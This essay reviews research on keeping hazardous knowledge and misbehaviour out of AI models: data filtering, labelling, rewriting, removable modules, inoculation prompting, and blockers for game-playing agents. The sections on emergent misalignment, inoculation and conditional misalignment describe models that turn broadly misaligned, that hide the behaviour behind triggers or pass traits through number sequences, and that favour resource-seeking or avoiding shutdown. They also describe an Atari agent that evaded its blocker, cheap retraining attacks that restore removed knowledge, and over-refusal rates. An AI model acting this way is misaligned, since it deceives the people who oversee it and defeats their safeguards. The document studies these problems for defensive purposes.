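Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tested a similar filter at Anthropic that removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It lowered a model's score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. Both models trained on the same number of documents, and the filtered one showed no significant drop on any of the tests of harmless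 capabilities. When the team made the filter more aggressive, performance on ordinary chemistry and biology fell most.

Chen and colleagues also found that a good classifier can make a poor filter. Of the six types they tried, a large language model with written instructions was the best at sorting artificial test documents. But when they used it to recheck the documents that their main classifier had flagged, the filter stopped working, and the harmful score rose slightly. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

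### How long the ignorance lasts

*Deep Ignorance* then tested whether further training could teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as models with post-training safeguards could withstand. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, as an honest user might do to adapt a model, quickly undid circuit breaking but did not teach the filtered models the missing material.

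That is a lot of training by the standards of earlier work, but it is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 for someone who already has suitable text and the skill to use it. *Deep Ignorance* had also conceded that computing is a minor obstacle. It expects good data to be harder to get, and notes that building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

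Data is a much smaller obstacle for the protein language models that Maiwald and colleagues studied, because most of the relevant sequences are public. These models learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, much as a chatbot learns to predict words. The team trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially at larger sizes, but barely changed their predictions for other proteins. Further training on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost ability, for under $80 even in the largest model. The team trained each model only once, so the exact trend with size is uncertain.

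### When the information is in the prompt

Users can restore facts that filtering removed by pasting them into the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, asking them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, so they could evidently still read and use a technical passage whose contents they had not learned in pretraining.

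This is a weakness if the model has a search tool, although the team notes that someone with such a tool could read the documents directly. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no defence withstood an attack that combined further training with the abstracts. The same weakness could help legitimate users, because a company that runs its own model could connect it to a database of sensitive papers for trusted researchers only.

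### Filtering single tokens, and teaching refusal

Filtering whole documents discards harmless text along with a dangerous paragraph, and it can miss a few dangerous sentences in a document that looks harmless. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to learn anything dangerous. A small classifier labelled each token as medical or not. In one version they masked the loss on medical tokens, and in another they also replaced those tokens with a blank.

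For the same damage to biology knowledge, both versions removed more medical knowledge than document filtering did. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the model with blanked tokens using only 1/7,000 of the computing power. To match the model trained on filtered documents, it needed about 1/30.

A model with so little medical knowledge might fail to recognise the requests it should refuse. Rathi and Radford first used linear probes on the models' activations to check whether they could still recognise medical text. The probes were only slightly less accurate on filtered models than on the unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew. They then trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse consumer health questions while answering ordinary requests, and tested them on new examples of both.

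The result depended on the type of filter. The model with blanked tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The loss-masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model learned the task badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. So a developer can teach a filtered model to refuse requests in the removed field, but document filtering, the method *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic used, did worst in this test.

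Rathi and Radford think the task is easy for token-filtered models because they only have to separate words they have trained on from words they haven't. That distinction doesn't help with toxicity, since insults consist mostly of familiar words, which would explain why Longpre and colleagues found that detection got worse. It should also fail within the removed field, where everything is unfamiliar, and probes on the filtered models were indeed poor at distinguishing text on neurology from text on infectious disease. A filtered model may therefore be able to refuse a whole field, but not to answer harmless questions within it while refusing dangerous ones.

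In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse hazardous biology questions, but it also refused 97 of 166 harmless virology questions. They trained a second version to give the hazardous answers too, but only after a special marker that users never receive. This version refused 33 of the harmless questions. When the models had to write out their answers, it refused 87.9% of hazardous questions, slightly fewer than the first version's 94.7%.

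The team also varied how many of the marked answers were correct. Across 24 runs, the models that knew more of the hazardous material refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This suggests that knowing the material helps a model judge which requests to refuse. The evidence about filtering is indirect, however, because all of these models had normal pretraining, including the one that refused too much. The method also requires the developer to keep the weights private.

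### Why filtering might work for knowledge but not behaviour

When the *Deep Ignorance* team attacked models that another group had trained on text filtered for general harmfulness, the filtering did not consistently protect them. This difference between toxicity filtering and biology filtering puzzled the team.

The researchers suspect that filtering works on scientific facts because few documents contain them. A willingness to go along with harmful requests needs no such facts, so a model might rebuild it from a few examples. They did not test this hypothesis.

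Removing one body of facts from training may leave a gap that related facts can't fill. Results from protein models largely fit this idea. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, a mid-sized model got worse mainly at those families. But training the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had always allowed, also improved its predictions about mutations in viral proteins. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model, although the unfiltered model also improved with the same training.

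The hypothesis also implies that relearning should take a lot of data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues measured this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), using small models trained on Wikipedia. They trained one version without biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. They compared both with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. The table shows their results alongside those of the other two teams.

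| Experiment | What the filter removed | Further training needed to restore it, relative to a post-training method |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9 billion parameters | Documents related to biothreats | More than 10 times |
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion | Medical documents | 1.5 times |
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion | Medical tokens, by loss masking | 3 times |
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion | Medical tokens, by blanking | 13 times |
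| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million | Biology articles | 6.5 times |
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million | Biology and neighbouring subjects | 7 times |

Filtering lasted longer than the post-training method in all six rows, by margins that ranged from slight to large. Every row concerns knowledge, so the kind of target can't explain the variation. Some of it probably comes from how thorough the filter was. Medicine, for example, comes up in many kinds of documents, and a document filter leaves many of those mentions in place.

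Filtered models may resist relearning a subject for reasons beyond missing facts. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained models on a filtered corpus and, at intervals, pushed them to become worse at predicting medical text. With one billion parameters, such a model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one that had only been through filtering. Both had missed the same documents, so the extra resistance seems to come from how readily the network can learn the subject, though the treatment may also have erased whatever the filter had let through. A different addition to filtering worked less well in *Deep Ignorance*. Mixing false biology into the training text often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it made the models better at guessing.

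Another, simpler explanation is that the biology experiments measured whether a model knew the answer, while the experiments on toxicity and compliance measured what a model was willing to say. If asked for help with a weapon, the filtered biology model might eagerly agree but give a useless answer. Filtering would then have removed the ability to help but not the willingness, and the two sets of results would not conflict. Settling this would require filtering both a set of facts and a behaviour out of the same model, then spending the same amount of training on restoring each. Such an experiment doesn't seem to exist yet.

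*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, also says that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. It adds that removing harmful examples can be ten times as effective against tampering as later defences, though it may impair useful abilities. The tenfold figure matches the one in *Deep Ignorance*, so it is probably not independent confirmation.

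### What doctors and defenders lose

Knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with knowledge needed to make weapons, and filters aren't precise enough to separate the two. According to Shilov and colleagues, the *Deep Ignorance* filter catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Many of the harmless documents it removes presumably concern infectious disease, since its keywords come from that field.

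Rathi and Radford's models suggest what a patient or doctor might encounter if a filter removed too much. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Their answers gave no warning that the models lacked the knowledge, and were often fluent nonsense. One answer listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. Refusal training would hide such answers, but the patient would still get no help.

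Filtering is a particular problem for people who defend against biological threats, because they need to discuss the hazard itself. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in national plans for responding to a biological attack. The user could be a student, an official trying to fix the plans, or an attacker. A laboratory safety officer might also ask whether a proposed experiment is dangerous. The probes suggest that a filtered model might recognise that the question belongs to a sensitive field, but it might be unable to predict what could go wrong. None of these filtering experiments tested that ability. Putting the relevant papers in the prompt might help, but the officer would have to know which ones to supply.

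### Keeping the knowledge in removable parameters

A developer can train on dangerous text instead of deleting it, but confine what the model learns from it to a part of the network that is easy to remove. Shilov and colleagues did this with biology in their Wikipedia model. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units. Articles labelled as biology could change only these reserved parameters. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved parameters off so that the network learned to work without them. They trained the network normally on the rest. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero, which removed most of the model's knowledge of biology.

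The method works better than filtering when a classifier misses some documents. In a separate test, the team trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The model trained on 144 million tokens of this unlabelled Spanish, but after removal it retained only about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from one million. Once the reserved parameters had begun to specialise in Spanish, the unlabelled Spanish text mostly updated those parameters too.

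On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology than either filter, and kept more medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the stricter one. Relearning biology took as much text as it did after strict filtering. The method also made the model slightly worse overall, as if it had been trained with about 5% less computing power. The model was very small, and the team measured only how well it predicted text, so the results are weak evidence about practical skills.

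Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to four subjects at once and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module for each subject: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for the public. With a module off, the model performed much like one trained on filtered data, and this held as the models grew. Filtering would require a separate training run for each combination of subjects, so offering five combinations with modules took a fifth as much training.

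Roland and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore a missing subject with about half a million tokens of further training, far fewer than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect a better-equipped attacker would partly succeed. The developer also has to keep the complete model secret, since anyone who stole it would also get the virology module. The public would still be using a model without that module, which may be no better than a filtered one at telling dangerous virology questions from harmless ones.

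## Labelling or rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

A developer can put a warning label on a harmful passage or rewrite it to explain the harm, rather than confining dangerous knowledge to separate modules in the network. The model still reads about the subject, so it may learn to recognise abuse or dangerous requests without learning to produce them.

### Labels in front of toxic text

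Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, developed two kinds of toxicity label at NVIDIA. They split a pretraining corpus into 2,000-token samples and scored each one for toxicity with Perspective API. About 4% scored above 0.5, and 35% scored below 0.1. Their first method, MEDA, put a number in front of samples from these two groups, such as "toxicity: 0.5". The second, INST, used plain words, such as "This is a non-toxic post." They left the samples in between and some from both groups unlabelled, so the models also learned from ordinary text. When the model is in use, the developer puts the non-toxic label in front of the prompt.

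The team gave the models prompts to continue and counted how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Filtering reduced this rate by 17% and INST reduced it by 61%, averaged over four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Most of INST's advantage came from having the label in the prompt, so anyone who controls the prompt can largely undo it by leaving the label out, or use the toxic label to get more toxic text.

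The results on recognition count against the view that filtering weakens it. The models had to judge whether posts were offensive, lewd or insulting, with 32 examples in the prompt. INST raised AUROC by 1.3%, but filtering raised it by 2.5%. In a larger model (8.3 billion parameters), INST raised it by 12.7% and filtering by 11.5%. This filter replaced every toxic sample with a non-toxic one, whereas Longpre and colleagues' filters only removed documents. When Prabhumoye's team removed the most toxic 2.5% of documents without replacing them, detection fell by 8%. That suggests losing text matters more than losing toxicity, but 2.5% is very little text, and the comparison used only a model with 357 million parameters. This explanation also conflicts with Wang and colleagues' Reddit experiment, in which only the toxic sentences helped.

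Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, labelled single sentences. A classifier estimated how objectionable each sentence was, and the team put a special token for "good" or "bad" in front of it. If a document consists of sentences x₁, x₂, … with labels c₁, c₂, …, ordinary pretraining maximises

log π(x₁, x₂, …),

while this method, called conditional training, maximises

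log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …).

In conditional training, the model learns what text tends to follow each label, and in use it starts from the "good" one. For a model with 124 million parameters trained on 3.3 billion tokens, this reduced the average toxicity score of the output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering came second on toxicity, but unlike conditional training, it made the model less accurate at predicting the last word of a passage. Filtering did better at writing Python code that follows a style guide.

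Korbak and colleagues also tested the timing of labels meant to stop models from revealing personal information, using them either throughout pretraining or only in the second half. The score for leaked information was 0.0013 with labels throughout and 0.0018 with late labels. An automated attacker needed ten rounds of prompting to make the model trained with labels throughout leak as much as a late-label model did after one round.

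### Rewriting harmful text and teaching refusals

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined labelling with rewriting in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They first scored web text for harm from 0 (suitable for anyone, including children) to 5 (violent threats or instructions for a crime). Mild swearing scored 1, and stereotypes or a brief mention of weapons scored 3. Two classifiers scored each document, and the team used the higher score to miss as little harmful text as possible.

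A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrote documents that scored from 1 to 3 into formats for schoolchildren, such as textbook chapters, podcasts and conversations. It was instructed to keep the ideas, explain why they are sensitive and make every sentence harmless even when quoted alone. It turned one web page, about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation between a parent and a child. The opening of the rewrite explains the racism behind the lynchings but doesn't mention the town or the year, so rewriting can lose facts too.

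The team turned documents with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and explains why. They then rewrote these dialogues as articles that teach the same lesson, which they call moral education.

They also inserted a special tag at a random 5% of positions in unsafe text. The tag allows safe beam search when the model is in use, which keeps several candidate continuations as the model writes. At each step, the method discards the half most likely to have the tag as their next token, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

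All the models then went through instruction tuning that included refusals, and afterwards they fulfilled almost no harmful requests. But a short round of further training on school mathematics, with nothing harmful in it, made the ordinary model comply much more often. Maini and colleagues therefore compared their recipes after the mathematics training, using attack success, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled.

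| Pretraining text | Attack success | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Safe text only (score 0) | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Safe text and rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% | not reported |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| The same plus the tag and safe beam search | 8.4% | not reported |

Training on safe text alone made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests than training on raw text. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe patterns can't learn how to respond to them. But the attack tests don't show whether the model had trouble recognising the requests. The filter is also far stricter than most, because it removes everything scored above 0, even text that contains the word "damn".

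The rewritten text lowered attack success by about 10 points compared with safe text alone. This is the most relevant comparison, but it lacks a control for the rewriting itself. Rewriting harmless documents in the same explanatory style might also have helped, since the rewritten text slightly improved general scores too. The refusals and moral lessons lowered attack success by a further 13.6 points, but they teach almost exactly what the test measures, so this drop is little evidence of whether a model benefits from reading harmful material.

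The tag worked best when it was present from pretraining onwards, with attack success of about 8%, compared with about 30% when the team introduced it only during instruction tuning. On 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, the safety-pretrained model was no less helpful than the ordinary one, though the paper mentions a modest rise in unnecessary refusals.

### When to introduce the safety data

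Some of the same researchers then tested whether to include this material from the beginning of training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten text, refusals and tags at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%, and used only safe text before that point. They trained a fourth model only on safe text.

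The best starting point depended on the decoding method. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20% or 60% complied with the fewest harmful requests, and the model trained only on safe text complied with the most. The last result agrees with the earlier ablation but is not fully independent confirmation, because it comes from the same data and model design. After the mathematics training, starting at about 20% was best. With safe beam search, starting from the beginning was best in all these tests.

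The pattern was different for attacks with GCG, the automated prompt search that Li and colleagues also used. The models that started at 20% or 60% resisted these attacks much better than the others under safe beam search, but the timing made no noticeable difference under ordinary sampling.

Sam and colleagues also measured recognition more directly, with linear probes that separated safe from unsafe web text. The probes did better the earlier the interventions began, especially when the data included tags. So the earliest start gave the clearest internal distinction but not always the safest behaviour. They suggest that a model that learns general language first may absorb the safety lessons more deeply, and that a model needs long training with tags before they become a reliable signal. They did not test either explanation.

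A later start also meant fewer rewritten documents and refusals, which confounds timing with quantity. Safety didn't rise steadily with quantity, so timing probably has some effect too. But every delayed schedule began with safe text, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a model is trained on raw harmful text first and gets the interventions later, as it would for any developer who starts from an existing model.

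Filtering may also have reduced factual knowledge. Accuracy on trivia questions was 12.7% with the earliest start and 6.0% with safe text only. But Maini and colleagues found almost no loss in their own comparison (35.2% with raw text and 34.6% with safe text), so the size of the reduction is unclear.

### The case for removing bad examples

The strongest evidence for deletion comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant answered a user's request with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would wish for. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers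 20% of the time, including praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. A fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

Models trained in the same way on secure code did not develop this behaviour, so in this case leaving out the bad examples prevented the damage entirely. The damage was also much broader than the examples would suggest. Stopping the training early would probably not have helped, because misalignment kept growing while the model was still learning the task. The effect does not depend on earlier safety training, since it also appeared in a base version of Qwen2.5-Coder that had only been pretrained.

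*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a possible explanation for why the harm spreads. Training may make the model bad in general more easily than it makes the model bad only at code.

These examples show an assistant doing harm itself. Most harmful text in a pretraining corpus shows or describes someone else doing it, which might matter less. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of text about AI systems, a kind of description that could matter a lot to an AI assistant. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters. For one model, they used a keyword filter to remove most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines. This removed about 9% of the documents, so they repeated others to keep the corpus the same size. They trained two more models on all the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved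 badly for one model and well for the other.

To test the models, the team told them that they were AI assistants and gave them thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that it would serve a system that wanted, for example, to gain resources or avoid being shut down. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training.

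| Pretraining text | Scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI clearly helped, and the corpus size was the same, so a shortage of text can't explain the difference. However, random choice would score 50%, so the models that scored 45% or 51% were choosing close to randomly. Filtering therefore led a model that would otherwise have had almost no preference to favour the aligned action.

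Adding good examples worked better than filtering. Many of the added documents describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and decides against it. Filtering the corpus as well helped little more. The model trained with the added examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model, after post-training and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

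Post-training also changed the ranking. The model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI became less misaligned than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that the stories had taught it more clearly what to avoid, as in the 4chan experiment. If so, harmful pretraining text may do less lasting damage than the scores before post-training indicate. The team had the budget for only one training run of each kind, and the models were tested on choosing between two written actions, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

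The added good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment, so a developer who relied on them would still need to check later fine-tuning data.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the user's request so that it asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class about security. This avoided most of the harm, and the model no longer gave misaligned answers to their usual questions. They concluded that the assistant's apparent intent matters, as well as the content of its answers.

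*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a general method. Before fine-tuning, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts asking for the unwanted behaviour, but leaves the answers unchanged. When the model is later used without the instruction, it shows much less of the behaviour.

The first test used harmless habits. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on mathematics answers in Spanish and capital letters, learned both. Adding an instruction to the training prompts that asked for one habit let the model learn the other without it. When the prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When they asked for capitals instead, it answered in Spanish in ordinary letters.

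To reduce emergent misalignment, the team used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which greatly reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code, on answers that cheated at their task, and on unpopular tastes in art and music. The model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent, so the method limited how far the behaviour spread but did not stop the model from learning it.

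Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad answer less surprising, so training changes the model as a whole less. A simple calculation shows how this could work. If the model gives probability p to the next token in a training example, the loss is −log p, and the push to raise that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability of a Spanish word after an English question from 0.01 to 0.9, then 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.1, and training puts much less pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

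Two findings support this account. An instruction of similar length and style that did not mention the bad behaviour gave no protection. When an instruction relied on an invented fact, such as that a person called Bob speaks Spanish, it worked only after the model had learned that fact. Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) also found that instructions that bring out more of the bad behaviour before training give better protection afterwards, so a developer can compare instructions without training a model on each one.

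The same dependence can be a weakness. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many such instructions fail to bring out misaligned behaviour, possibly because the original model refuses to follow them. The researchers wrote ten versions of one instruction and chose the best, which asked the model to play a villainous advisor. A model with strong safety training could therefore be harder to inoculate.

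### Whether context matters more than presence

The insecure-code experiments seem to show that the context of bad material matters more than its presence. Training on identical code caused broad misalignment when the assistant covertly inserted it, and apparently none when the user asked for it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this conclusion by asking questions that resembled the training data.

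They started with the educational version. Using GPT-4.1, they found significant misalignment when the question mentioned an educational purpose. The original test had missed it because its questions didn't mention one.

Models trained with inoculation on insecure code, answers in the persona of Hitler, or obvious lies had the same problem. They behaved well in ordinary tests but badly when the prompt included the inoculating instruction. Harmless instructions of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning, could also trigger the bad behaviour. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning. This matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation to train its production models, although that training was probably closer to the conditions that reduced the problem.

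Diluting bad examples with good ones also hid the behaviour. In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to the general questions, but when the team changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

The effect was larger with code. The team mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and tested GPT-4o with and without an instruction to format its answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code in the mix, 22.3% of answers were misaligned when the instruction was present. Without the instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the mix was insecure code. Training on up to 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code did not remove the conditional misalignment either.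 A coding agent would encounter such a cue in almost every task, though a general chatbot might rarely do so.

These results support the weaker claim that context strongly affects where a model will show a bad behaviour, and often how frequently, but the model may still have learned it. Deleting the bad examples avoids this problem if the developer can find them all. Dubiński and colleagues still consider the other methods useful, as long as nobody takes a clean result on standard tests as proof of safety, because they reduce misalignment both with and without a cue.

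*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes models that still show the unwanted trait when someone asks for it. Pairing the inoculating instruction with some good answers during training substantially reduced this but did not eliminate it. Another version ties the behaviour to a password, which a developer could block when the model is in use.

These results don't show that rewritten web text has the same weakness. The fine-tuning examples show an assistant doing harm, while a rewritten web page explains harm that someone else did and replaces the original page in the training data. Labelled text is closer to inoculation, because the model learns to continue harmful passages when the label is present. It would make sense to test a model trained on labelled text with phrases that resemble its labels, as Dubiński and colleagues did with inoculation. Neither Korbak and colleagues nor Prabhumoye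 and colleagues report such a test.

### What these methods still need from a classifier

Labelling and rewriting still require scoring the whole corpus to find harmful text, as filtering does. When a harmless document is wrongly flagged, a filter loses it, while a labelling system keeps it but teaches the model to associate it with toxicity. Perspective API tends to overrate the toxicity of text by and about minorities, so asking a model trained on its scores for non-toxic text could steer it away from African-American English, even though every document is still in the corpus. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that biased scores could affect their method.

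Maini and colleagues tried several language models as classifiers before choosing two, and some made strange errors. One gave an article about robotic sunglasses a 4, citing self-harm and radiation. Another flagged Christmas worksheets for kindergarten as illegal activity. The chosen pair still overrated many safe documents, partly because the team always took the higher of the two scores. With rewriting, such an error results in a needless warning and perhaps some lost detail, which is usually better than losing the document.

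Missed documents are a problem for every method. A harmful passage without a label gives the model no signal to treat it differently from ordinary text. The classifier also has to use the right definition of harm. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, training on unpopular tastes in music led to misalignment, and no normal safety filter would flag such tastes.

Sometimes a document contains nothing for a classifier to find. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining numbers could still make another model misaligned.

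Inoculation can work with less information, because the developer needs to describe the unwanted behaviour but doesn't always need to identify the bad examples. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 12,000 coding examples, half of them insecure and marked by a secret trigger phrase. They added an instruction to every example saying that the assistant was evil only when the prompt contained an unusual token. This largely prevented the trigger from causing misaligned answers, although the instruction did not name the trigger and nobody had sorted the examples. They also found early signs that inoculation can stop traits from passing through data such as number sequences.

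## Game-playing agents kept away from catastrophes

A language model learns from text that already exists, so a developer can search it for hazards before training. In reinforcement learning, the agent produces its own data by acting. To keep a hazard out of that data, someone has to stop the agent before it takes a harmful action. This is part of the problem of safe exploration, in which an agent must try unfamiliar actions to learn, but some of them could break a robot or injure a person.

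A common solution is a program that checks every action the agent proposes and replaces the dangerous ones. Researchers call it a shield, a safety filter or a blocker. It affects the training data much as a data filter does, because the crashes it prevents never appear in the data.

### Blocking catastrophes in three Atari games

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent play an Atari game and saw each action before it took effect. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of its normal reward. After about 4.5 hours, the team trained a neural network to imitate the person's decisions. This blocker then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full game speed. The team set its threshold to err toward blocking safe actions rather than allowing catastrophes.

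Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the team chose outcomes to count as catastrophes. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner, usually by touching the Coyote. The agent could avoid all of these by changing course at the last moment, so the person didn't have to be good at the games.

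Without supervision, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

An earlier blocker for Road Runner had worked well for 16 million frames before the death rate rose almost to the unsupervised level. By dying at the right moment, the agent could repeat part of the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but the agent eventually learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote. The blocker probably failed because this position looked unlike the deaths in its training examples. The team spent 20 minutes correcting labels in those examples and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate by a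 factor of 20.

### What the Pong agent had learned

The zero for Pong excludes catastrophes that the agent attempted and the blocker stopped. Even after mastering Pong, the agent attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode, or about one every 83 episodes.

One possible cause was chance. The agent's learning algorithm, A3C, picks actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, so it will occasionally pick an unlikely bad action. The other possible cause was catastrophic forgetting. Saunders and colleagues tested these explanations by switching off the randomness, the learning, or both.

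| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Learning continues | Learning stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Actions drawn at random from the policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action every time | 0.079 | 0 |

The catastrophe rate fell only when learning stopped. Removing the randomness from the agent's choices while it was still learning raised the rate, perhaps because an agent that always takes its most probable action will repeat a bad one until training corrects it. The policy was also unstable. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. A developer could freeze the network before use, but would need to check that this probability was low at that point.

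At 0.012 attempts per episode, an agent that kept learning after the blocker was removed would cause about 12 catastrophes in 1,000 episodes. Saunders and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a comparison agent. A person blocked its catastrophic actions at first, but afterwards it was only penalized for them. In Pong and Road Runner, each penalty was larger than the total reward the agent could get in an episode. The agent's catastrophe rate fell to a low level but did not seem to be approaching zero in any of the games.

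The figure of 12 is a rough estimate, because a blocked agent has no experience of what comes after a catastrophe. In Pong, a catastrophe would leave its paddle in a part of the screen it had never played from. That matters little in a video game, but a robot would need to recover, and the blocker would have prevented it from practising how.

The Pong agent received a penalty for each attempt, so its training still contained some information about the hazard. But it made fewer attempts as it improved, so its training included less of this information over time. Any agent that becomes good at avoiding a hazard could have this problem, with or without a blocker.

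### How success leads to forgetting

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied this kind of forgetting in Q-learning. A Q-learning agent estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in state s, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step, training moves the estimate towards a target,

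y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. The discount γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A deep Q-network (DQN) makes these estimates with a neural network. It stores recent steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples of them. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, an agent that reaches a new level may forget how to play earlier ones, and the buffer counters this by mixing old experience with new.

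But the buffer holds only a fixed number of steps. Once the agent reliably avoids danger, new safe steps gradually replace the old dangerous ones. With no dangerous steps left to correct them, the network's estimates for dangerous states drift as it learns other things, and eventually the agent returns to the danger. A very large penalty doesn't prevent this, because the record of the penalty leaves the buffer too.

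Keeping every step forever would not help much either, since dangerous steps would become an ever smaller share of the data. If one step in 100,000 is dangerous, a buffer of a million steps holds about ten dangerous ones, and a training batch of 32 includes one only about once in 3,000 batches. The Pong agent was even more prone to forgetting, because A3C has no replay buffer and learns only from its latest steps. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports that small replay buffers cause high and unstable forgetting in Q-learning, which fits this account.

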